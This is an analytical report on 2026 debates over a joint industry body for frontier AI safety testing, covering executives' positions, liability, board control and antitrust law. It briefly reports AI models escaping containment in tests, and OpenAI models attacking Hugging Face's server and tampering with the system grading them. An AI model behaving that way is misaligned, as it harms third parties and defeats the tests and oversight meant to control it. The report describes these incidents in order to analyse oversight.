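Huang told the Dreamforce technology conference that safety was an engineering problem for companies to solve and that regulation could slow innovation, ETV Bharat reported. In an interview with The New York Times, he dismissed warnings of human extinction as unscientific. He also said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down rather than release unsafe products, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). That is a stricter penalty than most supporters of a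 joint body have proposed, but without a regulator or a common test, each laboratory would have to decide for itself whether it had failed. Nvidia could lose chip sales if its customers trained fewer models.

### Meta, xAI and the European code

Meta and xAI had already faced a similar choice in July 2025, when the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts had drafted the code, with comments from companies and others, to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who accept the safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, agree to assess severe risks, use outside evaluators and report serious incidents. The code was a common set of rules for competitors to accept, but it did not create a joint industry body.

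Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that more than 40 large European companies had asked the European Commission to delay the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright rules as an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, though Google said it feared that the code and the Act would slow AI development in Europe.

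xAI's partial signature shows that a company could reject the copyright rules and still accept the safety ones. Meta did not take that option. Its refusal also suggests that its objection to common rules extends beyond rules written by its competitors, since neither Google nor OpenAI controlled this text. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and must show by other means that it does. By staying out of the code it avoided a common yardstick and kept the legal duty.

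### Incentives and responsibility

Zuckerberg mainly argues that companies already have good reasons to be careful. AI agents act on their users' behalf, so customers will choose the ones they trust, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". A company whose model causes harm also faces large legal claims. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent earlier in 2026 to strengthen its security, without asking anyone else to do the same. OpenAI's pauses that summer also support his argument, because no rule required them.

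Amodei shares some of this reasoning. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can spread responsible practices without any agreement between companies. But he also thinks commercial competition pushes companies away from such practices, and that setting a good example is no longer enough.

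The accidents of 2026 are the best evidence against relying on incentives alone. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that they had failed to contain models in tests. Each company already had an incentive to prevent this, since it could lose customers or be sued. But while customers soon notice an agent that deletes their files, they may never hear about one that attacks a stranger's server during a test.

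Liability gives strangers some protection, but it works slowly. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A bill of that size would worry any board, but dozens of states had sued in 2023 and did not get a settlement until 2026. Victims of a catastrophe also cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that regulation should add to existing liability, not replace it, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from claims.

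Zuckerberg also says each company must ensure its own technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). A joint body could make that responsibility less clear. A developer's staff may check a model less carefully because they expect an industry panel to find any faults. If the panel approves a model that later does harm, the developer can cite the approval in its defense. FINRA, the brokerage regulator on which Hassabis based his plan, has little role in approving new investment products, according to Antena 3. An AI body that tested models before release would take on more responsibility than FINRA does.

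Amodei's liability rule would stop developers from using an approval as a legal defense, but it would not stop their staff from becoming less careful after receiving one. Individual responsibility also does little to protect outsiders before an accident. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's models to attack it, and had no way to require better containment.

### Protection for incumbents and the wrong tests

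Opponents often suspect that large developers would use a joint body against smaller ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to meet heavy obligations. Il Foglio describes how Anthropic, which accepts embedded evaluators voluntarily, might gain an advantage once the state makes its competitors accept them too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances of principle and profit "Bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales for different reasons.

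Open-weight developers object to standards that would require them to monitor a model's users or withdraw the model when someone finds a fault. They can do neither once they publish a model, so such a standard would rule out open release, even for a fairly harmless model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors in September but wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive, and wrote that the frontier "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

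No standards body for frontier AI is operating yet, so nobody can measure how one would affect competition, but much would depend on whom the rules covered. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using a very large amount of computing power, which spares nearly all start-ups. Scripps News reported that Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the body's staff. Neither measure would satisfy Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who objects to a small group of "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules at all.

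Even well-drafted rules would conflict with open release in some cases. A limit based on capability would block publication of an open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen, and supporters would say that this was the limit's purpose. Zuckerberg, who has long championed open models, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The remaining disagreement is over who should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

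Another objection is that common standards could lock in the wrong tests. The science is young, and developers that must pass a particular test will tune their models to pass it. If they all use the same test, they can all miss the same danger, and replacing the test may take long negotiations. In the Hugging Face attack, the models tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, which shows how hard it is to foresee what a test should cover. In their 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic found different weaknesses because they brought different tests, which supports keeping some variety.

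Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that companies must keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways of testing and measuring models, or regulation will have less power, according to the Los Angeles Times. Supporters can answer that a common test need only be a minimum, and each company can add its own tests. A company's private tests can also be wrong, and fewer people will notice. The danger of making the wrong test standard is a good reason to avoid detailed, permanent standards, but a poor one for refusing to share test results or accounts of accidents.

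### China and trade secrets

Zuckerberg reportedly warned Trump that a delay of "even a month" could endanger the American lead over China (Tech Times UK, *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation*, 2026). Trump said in September that China would benefit if people came to doubt AI's development.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more formal version of this argument, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. They modelled a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the likelihood that there is a prize to win. Depending on these values, both sides pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints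 to catch up, as opponents of a slowdown expect China to do.

Amodei would try to prevent this by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The New Indian Express is less convinced. In the preprint's model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. By this reasoning, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might achieve more than export controls.

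The New Indian Express also doubts that countries could verify a speed limit. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground explosions. Amodei compares his speed limit to later treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks much like one where a model is answering customers' questions.

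These difficulties are serious for a global agreement on pace, but they matter less for a joint body that only tests models or shares information. A month of testing does not delay progress by a month if researchers work on the next model in the meantime. Scripps News reported that American developers can already submit a model for voluntary government review up to 30 days before its release, so even the Trump administration evidently considers some delays of that length tolerable.

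Companies on both sides of the debate worry about trade secrets. An evaluator who studies how a company trains its models may learn information a competitor would pay for, and may later work with that competitor. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared such leaks. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In those cases, no contract can both fully protect the secret and let the evaluator explain the danger.

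In most cases, it is easier to allow outside testing while protecting secrets. Anthropic gave METR broad access but withheld details of its models' architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents secrecy as a reason to have evaluators: the company cannot publish sensitive details about its computing power or training, so it shows them to outsiders who can report their conclusions. Fladgate reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, under which neither would keep the other's data. If signed, it would let direct competitors test each other's models while limiting leaks, though only for models already on sale.

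### What supporters stand to gain

Supporters of joint bodies have interests too. Amodei published his essay four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention, and Altman replied while OpenAI was still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Public pressure may well explain the timing, but it explains less of the content, because Amodei had recommended testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also already called in June 2026 for a law requiring frontier developers to engage an independent evaluator.

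Anthropic also filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, around when Amodei published an essay asking for regulation, The Decoder noted. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and had made a profit two quarters in a row. By December the company had listed at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Amodei's plans.

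The leading company benefits if all developers slow down and keep their relative positions, and a company about to sell shares wants to look responsible. But investors were paying for fast growth, which a real slowdown would reduce. The listing therefore gave Amodei reasons both to support pacing and to avoid it, and is weak evidence of which mattered more to him.

It is easier to check whether supporters want to head off law, because they publish what they ask legislators to do. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed the blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI released in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI was evidently trying to shape legislation, which can serve a company better than preventing it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually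 acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that industry would run both of the regulators under discussion in September, and that earlier proposals for binding review had all ended up voluntary.

Amodei's November proposals fit this suspicion less well. They would let the government stop a company from training a model, leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for all of this, though it might expect to cope with the rules better than its rivals.

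Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative writes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a good reason for someone other than the developers to choose the evaluators, as a joint body could, though they do not show that METR has been lenient towards Anthropic.

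### Words and conduct

The executives' records are mixed on both sides of the debate.

| Executive | A commitment or position matched by conduct | One unmet or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Google DeepMind agreed to government testing in November 2023; UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 | The standards body he proposed in July 2026, under government oversight, is not yet in operation |
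| Amodei | Promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026; METR had access by 15 October | Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and dropped the promise in February 2026 |
| Altman | Wrote on 13 September 2026 that OpenAI need not wait for a law; it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month | Promised employee-like access on 12 September; the terms of 16 November limit whom evaluators may speak to |
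| Musk | xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter of the EU code, and did | xAI promised a final safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August |
| Zuckerberg | Meta promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and did so in February 2025 | Meta promised an outside auditor on 29 September 2026; the deadline is 31 December |
| Huang | Called safety an engineering problem; Nvidia formed a coalition to build safety tools in summer 2026 | Nvidia made the same promise of an auditor, with the same deadline |

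Each company could do most of the things in the middle column on its own. Sharing control with competitors is a harder test, and none of these executives has yet had to obey a joint body's decision he disliked.

Zuckerberg's claim that Meta already uses independent evaluators has some support, since METR examined Meta's internal models in early 2026. His statement that Meta devotes a "significant majority" of its computing power to products for users, not to self-improving AI, is harder to check. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell when the training would otherwise have started, though METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to find out.

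## How ownership and boards shape the decision

Suppose a safety team wants its company to join a shared testing body and show that body every new model before release. If the head of research supports the request, it goes to the chief executive. The chief executive will usually consult the board, because membership would bind the company for years and could delay its products.

A board can overrule a chief executive and, in most companies, dismiss one. But shareholders elect the directors, so whoever holds most of the votes ultimately controls the board. At Meta that is Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chairman, whose shares carry about 61 per cent of the votes. If the directors dismissed him, he could elect new ones to reinstate him. Musk has similar power at SpaceX, whose stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated control in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic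 leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

At Google, the proposal would go to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who began running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026. He reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes that elect that board.

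OpenAI and Anthropic have each given power over the board to a separate body with a public mission. Each body is a small group whose members choose their own successors, without a vote by anyone outside it.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Safety committee or trust, and its powers | Stock-market status | Position on a joint body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all directors | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Private; put off its listing in 2026 | Working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic |
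| Anthropic | Seven co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of seven directors but cannot give orders | Listed in November 2026 | Working on the same body |
| Google | Page and Brin, with just over half | No trust; internal safety councils advise managers | Listed since 2004 | Working on the same body, which Hassabis proposed |
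| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | No trust | Listed since 2012 | Zuckerberg reportedly opposed an industry regulator |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | No trust | Listed in June 2026 | Musk proposed that rivals test one another's models |

All five companies have also promised independent board committees under the White House accord and aim to hold the first meetings by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

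### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to change who had final authority over their work. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported $650 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, then negotiated with Google for more independence. Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed.

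*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. According to The Verge Today's account of Olson's report, they reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Safety staff today use much the same argument for a joint institution. But DeepMind's plan would have given a new board control of only one laboratory, and competitors would not have had to follow the board's rules.

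Google called off the talks in late April 2021 and kept full ownership. It left the ethical review of DeepMind's work to a board of mostly Google executives, nearly the opposite of what the founders had asked for.

Google did not explain its refusal in detail. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) presumed that Google wanted to control the technology, and noted that Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future and that Alphabet had invested billions in it. DeepMind's finances make this reading plausible. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. Most of its income came from other Alphabet companies. Shareholders could fairly have asked why Google should keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled, and DeepMind had no other customer or investor ready to replace Google.

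Since then Google has drawn DeepMind closer. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up that job to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reported that Pichai told employees Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside work, and that the two had long discussed a role in which he could concentrate on shaping the future of AGI.

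The change came a few weeks after Hassabis proposed an industry standards body. It gives him more time to promote the plan, but he no longer runs the division that would have to hand over its models. If the body asked Google to hold back a Gemini model, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would have to comply, and neither wrote the proposal. Several engineers told Fortune (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026) that they feared losing Hassabis meant the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

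An independent DeepMind could have joined a shared testing scheme without asking Pichai. But it would still have needed Google's computing power, and a supplier that large can exert influence without a vote. Google has in any case backed the standards body under its present structure. The 2021 talks therefore show that a parent company will refuse to give up control of a laboratory, a much larger concession than letting outsiders test its models.

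### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's crisis of 2023 tested a board that already had the independence DeepMind's founders wanted. A six-member non-profit board controlled the whole company, including the commercial subsidiary in which Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion, and investors had no vote. The directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

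That October, Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *Decoding Intentions* (2023) with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper discusses costly signals, which are promises or actions that others can believe because the sender would lose something by going back on them. It compares two AI developers as an example. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's dangers, but Toner and her co-authors thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed this by making competitors hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. They wrote that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

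Altman objected to the paper in an email to colleagues, which The New York Times later described. He said that it was damaging at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. Sutskever later testified that he had also disapproved of the paper. Most companies would expect a director to raise such a criticism in the boardroom before publishing it. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, so a director who thought a competitor had behaved more safely had some reason to say so publicly.

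Altman then tried to have Toner removed. The New Yorker reported that some directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had misrepresented their views to one another. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had lied to them. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that Altman accepted he had been clumsy but denied trying to manipulate the board.

The dispute over the paper was only part of the case against Altman. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He also testified that the directors had rushed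 the process because they were inexperienced.

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the following weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic. Press reports at the time said that the board had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and to consider combining the companies, and that he had declined both. Sutskever later testified that the merger was discussed, but he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He said that the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, that he was very unhappy about it, and that the other directors were more favourable, Toner most of all. By his account it went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He was testifying two years later about a proposal he had opposed.

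A merger would have ended competition between two of the leading developers, a bigger step than any joint body that safety staff have proposed. It would also have resembled what OpenAI promises in its Charter, which is to stop competing with a careful rival and help it, but no one has shown that the directors were acting on that promise.

The dismissal lasted only days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many of them believed in Altman, and many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed.

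The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. Altman said at the time that he should have handled his disagreement with a former board member "with more grace and care". Two months later Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

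Altman's dismissal is better evidence about the limits of a board's power than about executive resistance, because WilmerHale's findings indicate that he was not resisting a safety proposal. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and investors could not outvote them. But the employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and Anthropic could decline to merge. A board that ordered a company to join a joint institution against its chief executive's wishes would need enough staff support. It might do better than the 2023 board, which never gave the employees a convincing explanation for its decision.

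### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors received the rest. The Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint the company's directors even if its stake changes, and it can remove them at any time.

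Before OpenAI could restructure, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and it accepted conditions from them. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices and can require changes, including stopping a model's release even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it.

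Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but he is not a director of the company. When OpenAI restructured, nearly everyone else on either board sat on both, so decisions would usually be reviewed for the Foundation by the same people who had approved them as company directors. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

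OpenAI's safety committee has the strongest formal powers of any at the five companies. Those powers cover OpenAI's own models and practices, and the attorneys general's conditions do not require the company to cooperate with competitors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. The trust owns a single special share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that there are meant to be five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

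NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would. Even that route was uncertain in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie.

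Anthropic's founders gained a new form of control when the company went public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders own a company that holds one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide while all seven remain. Amodei cannot decide alone, which makes his position weaker than Zuckerberg's or Musk's.

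Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees received shares that carry votes on a few specified matters. This would do little for a safety team that disagreed with the founders, because employees would need the founders' support to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board's membership gives that view some support. By October, the trust had elected three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. They have run or overseen large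 organisations in regulated industries and in government, which is useful experience for judging a standards body, but none of the three directors is an AI researcher.

The trust matters more in the long run. KSL reported that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Outsiders would then need several years to replace a majority of the directors, and the trust would be the main check on the board.

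### Whether either body could make its company join

Neither the trust nor OpenAI's safety committee can sign an agreement with a competitor. Each would have to use powers that its founders designed for other purposes.

Kolter's committee could treat an outside test as a safeguard and refuse to let OpenAI release a model until a shared testing body had examined it. OpenAI would then have to give that body access to the model or leave it unreleased. The committee could probably not use this power to make OpenAI pay membership fees, accept fines or share its findings with Google. The Foundation would have to impose those obligations by instructing OpenAI's directors or appointing new ones. It can legally replace the directors whenever it likes, but doing either would be difficult in practice because most of them are also members of the Foundation's own board.

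Anthropic's trust would act more slowly, but perhaps more independently. The trust's four directors are a majority of the seven-member board, so together they could direct management to join. The trustees have no shares at stake if they insist. But Amodei already wants common standards, so the trust has not had to force him to accept them. A conflict would be more likely over leaving. If a standards body ordered Anthropic to withhold a profitable model and the founders wanted to resign from the body, the trust's directors could vote against resigning. The founders might then try to win over the employees and overrule the trust. No such dispute has become public, so nobody knows whether the trustees would fight it or who would win.

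Either body could also take its company out of a joint institution for good reasons. A standards body might settle on a weak test and tell its members to rely on it, or its large members might use it against smaller ones. Trustees with a duty to the public would then have grounds to object, while ordinary directors might welcome the advantage.

Directors of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no special mission to cite, but they hardly need one, because American courts give directors wide freedom to decide what will serve a company over the long term. Avoiding an accident or a lawsuit is an easy purpose to defend. Directors of a public benefit corporation have somewhat better protection from shareholders who sue over lost profits, but they are not required to use it. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

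### What a stock-market listing changes

People often expect going public to make a company less careful, because shareholders want growth and can sell if they do not get it. Anthropic is the clearest test of this expectation so far. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after it had raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

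Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that giving Anthropic's founders extra votes would help insulate the company's leaders from shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Anthropic also told investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, The Straits Times reported. Someone who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to complain if the company joined a standards body that slowed its releases.

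Executives who are protected from investors can also persist with a bad decision. The Straits Times noted that Meta had for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before it settled the states' claims in August 2026. Those shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, and outside shareholders who wanted Meta to join a safety body would face the same obstacle.

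Voting power does not protect a company from its financial obligations. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and related infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so they make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. A long industry-wide slowdown could leave it unable to pay for data centres it had ordered expecting no slowdown.

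However, Anthropic can easily afford the short delay that a testing body would normally cause. Only $69.8 billion of the total fell due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing brought in more. Even if all its sales stopped for a month, it would lose less than $6 billion in revenue. A month of extra testing for one model would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones.

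On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had found the company's filing, made three weeks earlier, less firm. He took it to mean that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. In his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learned to improve themselves, the process Amodei wants governments to limit. Unless all developers slow down together, Amodei will have to choose between his promise and the plan he presented to investors.

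A listing also changes the position of the staff, whose threat to leave decided the crisis at OpenAI. Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Employees who have sold some shares can better afford to resign over safety, but those who still hold most of their shares have a reason to hope that nothing delays the next model. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger. OpenAI's employees face a similar conflict before any listing. The Irish Times reported in September that both companies were weighing calls for a pause while they planned to go public.

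Google competes with Anthropic but also held a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, around a tenth of the shares then outstanding. Anthropic gives most business partners that invest in it non-voting shares, so Google cannot use its stake to push Anthropic into a joint body or keep it out. But the stake slightly reduces what Google gains by taking Anthropic's customers. In the earlier two-company example, a company that stayed out of a testing scheme took 3 in sales from a rival that joined. If it owned a tenth of that rival, it would lose about 0.3 through its shares, leaving a gain of 2.7. Joining becomes the better choice only when the gain falls below 2. A stake of this size would therefore change Google's decision only if the decision was already close.

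### Whether control explains resistance

The table suggests a simple theory that companies under one person's control resist joint bodies, while companies with a public mission accept them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have mission-based governance bodies, support a common standard. Meta's controlling shareholder reportedly advised against it.

Musk does not fit this pattern, because he controls SpaceX at least as firmly as Zuckerberg controls Meta, yet he publicly agreed with Amodei and proposed that competitors test one another's models. Google does not fit well either. It has no mission-based body and two of its founders control its votes, yet it backs the standards body that Hassabis proposed. Control seems to explain how firmly a leader can act once he has decided. Zuckerberg can keep Meta out even if his chief scientist, his directors and most of his other shareholders would rather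 join. Musk could quickly commit SpaceX to mutual testing and just as quickly withdraw it. A joint body that admitted Meta or SpaceX would be wise to include penalties for leaving in the contract.

It is also hard to explain why a company changes its position by looking at its structure. Anthropic had its trust when it promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, when it dropped that promise in February 2026, and when Amodei called for a slower industry that September. OpenAI's structure did not change between October 2025 and autumn 2026, when Altman offered to slow down alongside his rivals. The breaches of July 2026 and the employee protests came shortly before both men spoke, and are more likely causes.

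Other differences could explain the pattern. Meta has promoted open-weight models, which common standards might restrict. A company's place in the race may also matter, since a leader gains most if everyone keeps their position. Google fits this explanation poorly, because its best released model in August 2026 trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta in a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Fortune. The founders' beliefs may explain both a company's structure and its policy on common standards. Amodei and his colleagues set up a trust because they already worried about what a company like theirs might do, and they would probably have favoured common standards without one.

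Five companies are too few to separate these explanations. If exactly one of the five opposed a joint body, and each was equally likely to be the opponent, it would be Meta or SpaceX two times in five. Counting companies this way also gives equal weight to a reported phone call, a conference remark and months of work on a standards body as evidence of what each company would do.

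## Competition law as an obstacle and as a reason given

A chief executive who wants to join a joint safety body, and whose board agrees, still has to ask whether it is legal. Agreements between rivals are suspect under American competition (antitrust) law, and the companies whose cooperation would do most for safety are one another's closest rivals. The law probably forbids some of what safety staff have asked for. It allows much of the rest, but an executive who would rather not cooperate can cite the law as a reason to refuse all of it.

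### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement, so it does not apply to a company that independently decides to delay its own model. But a court can infer an agreement from meetings, messages and behaviour, even without a signed document.

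Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of the 2026 proposals, describes the two tests that courts use. Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a judge will not consider whether they also did some good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years for making them.

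Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, whose steps the Supreme Court set out in Ohio v. American Express (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants may then show that it also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

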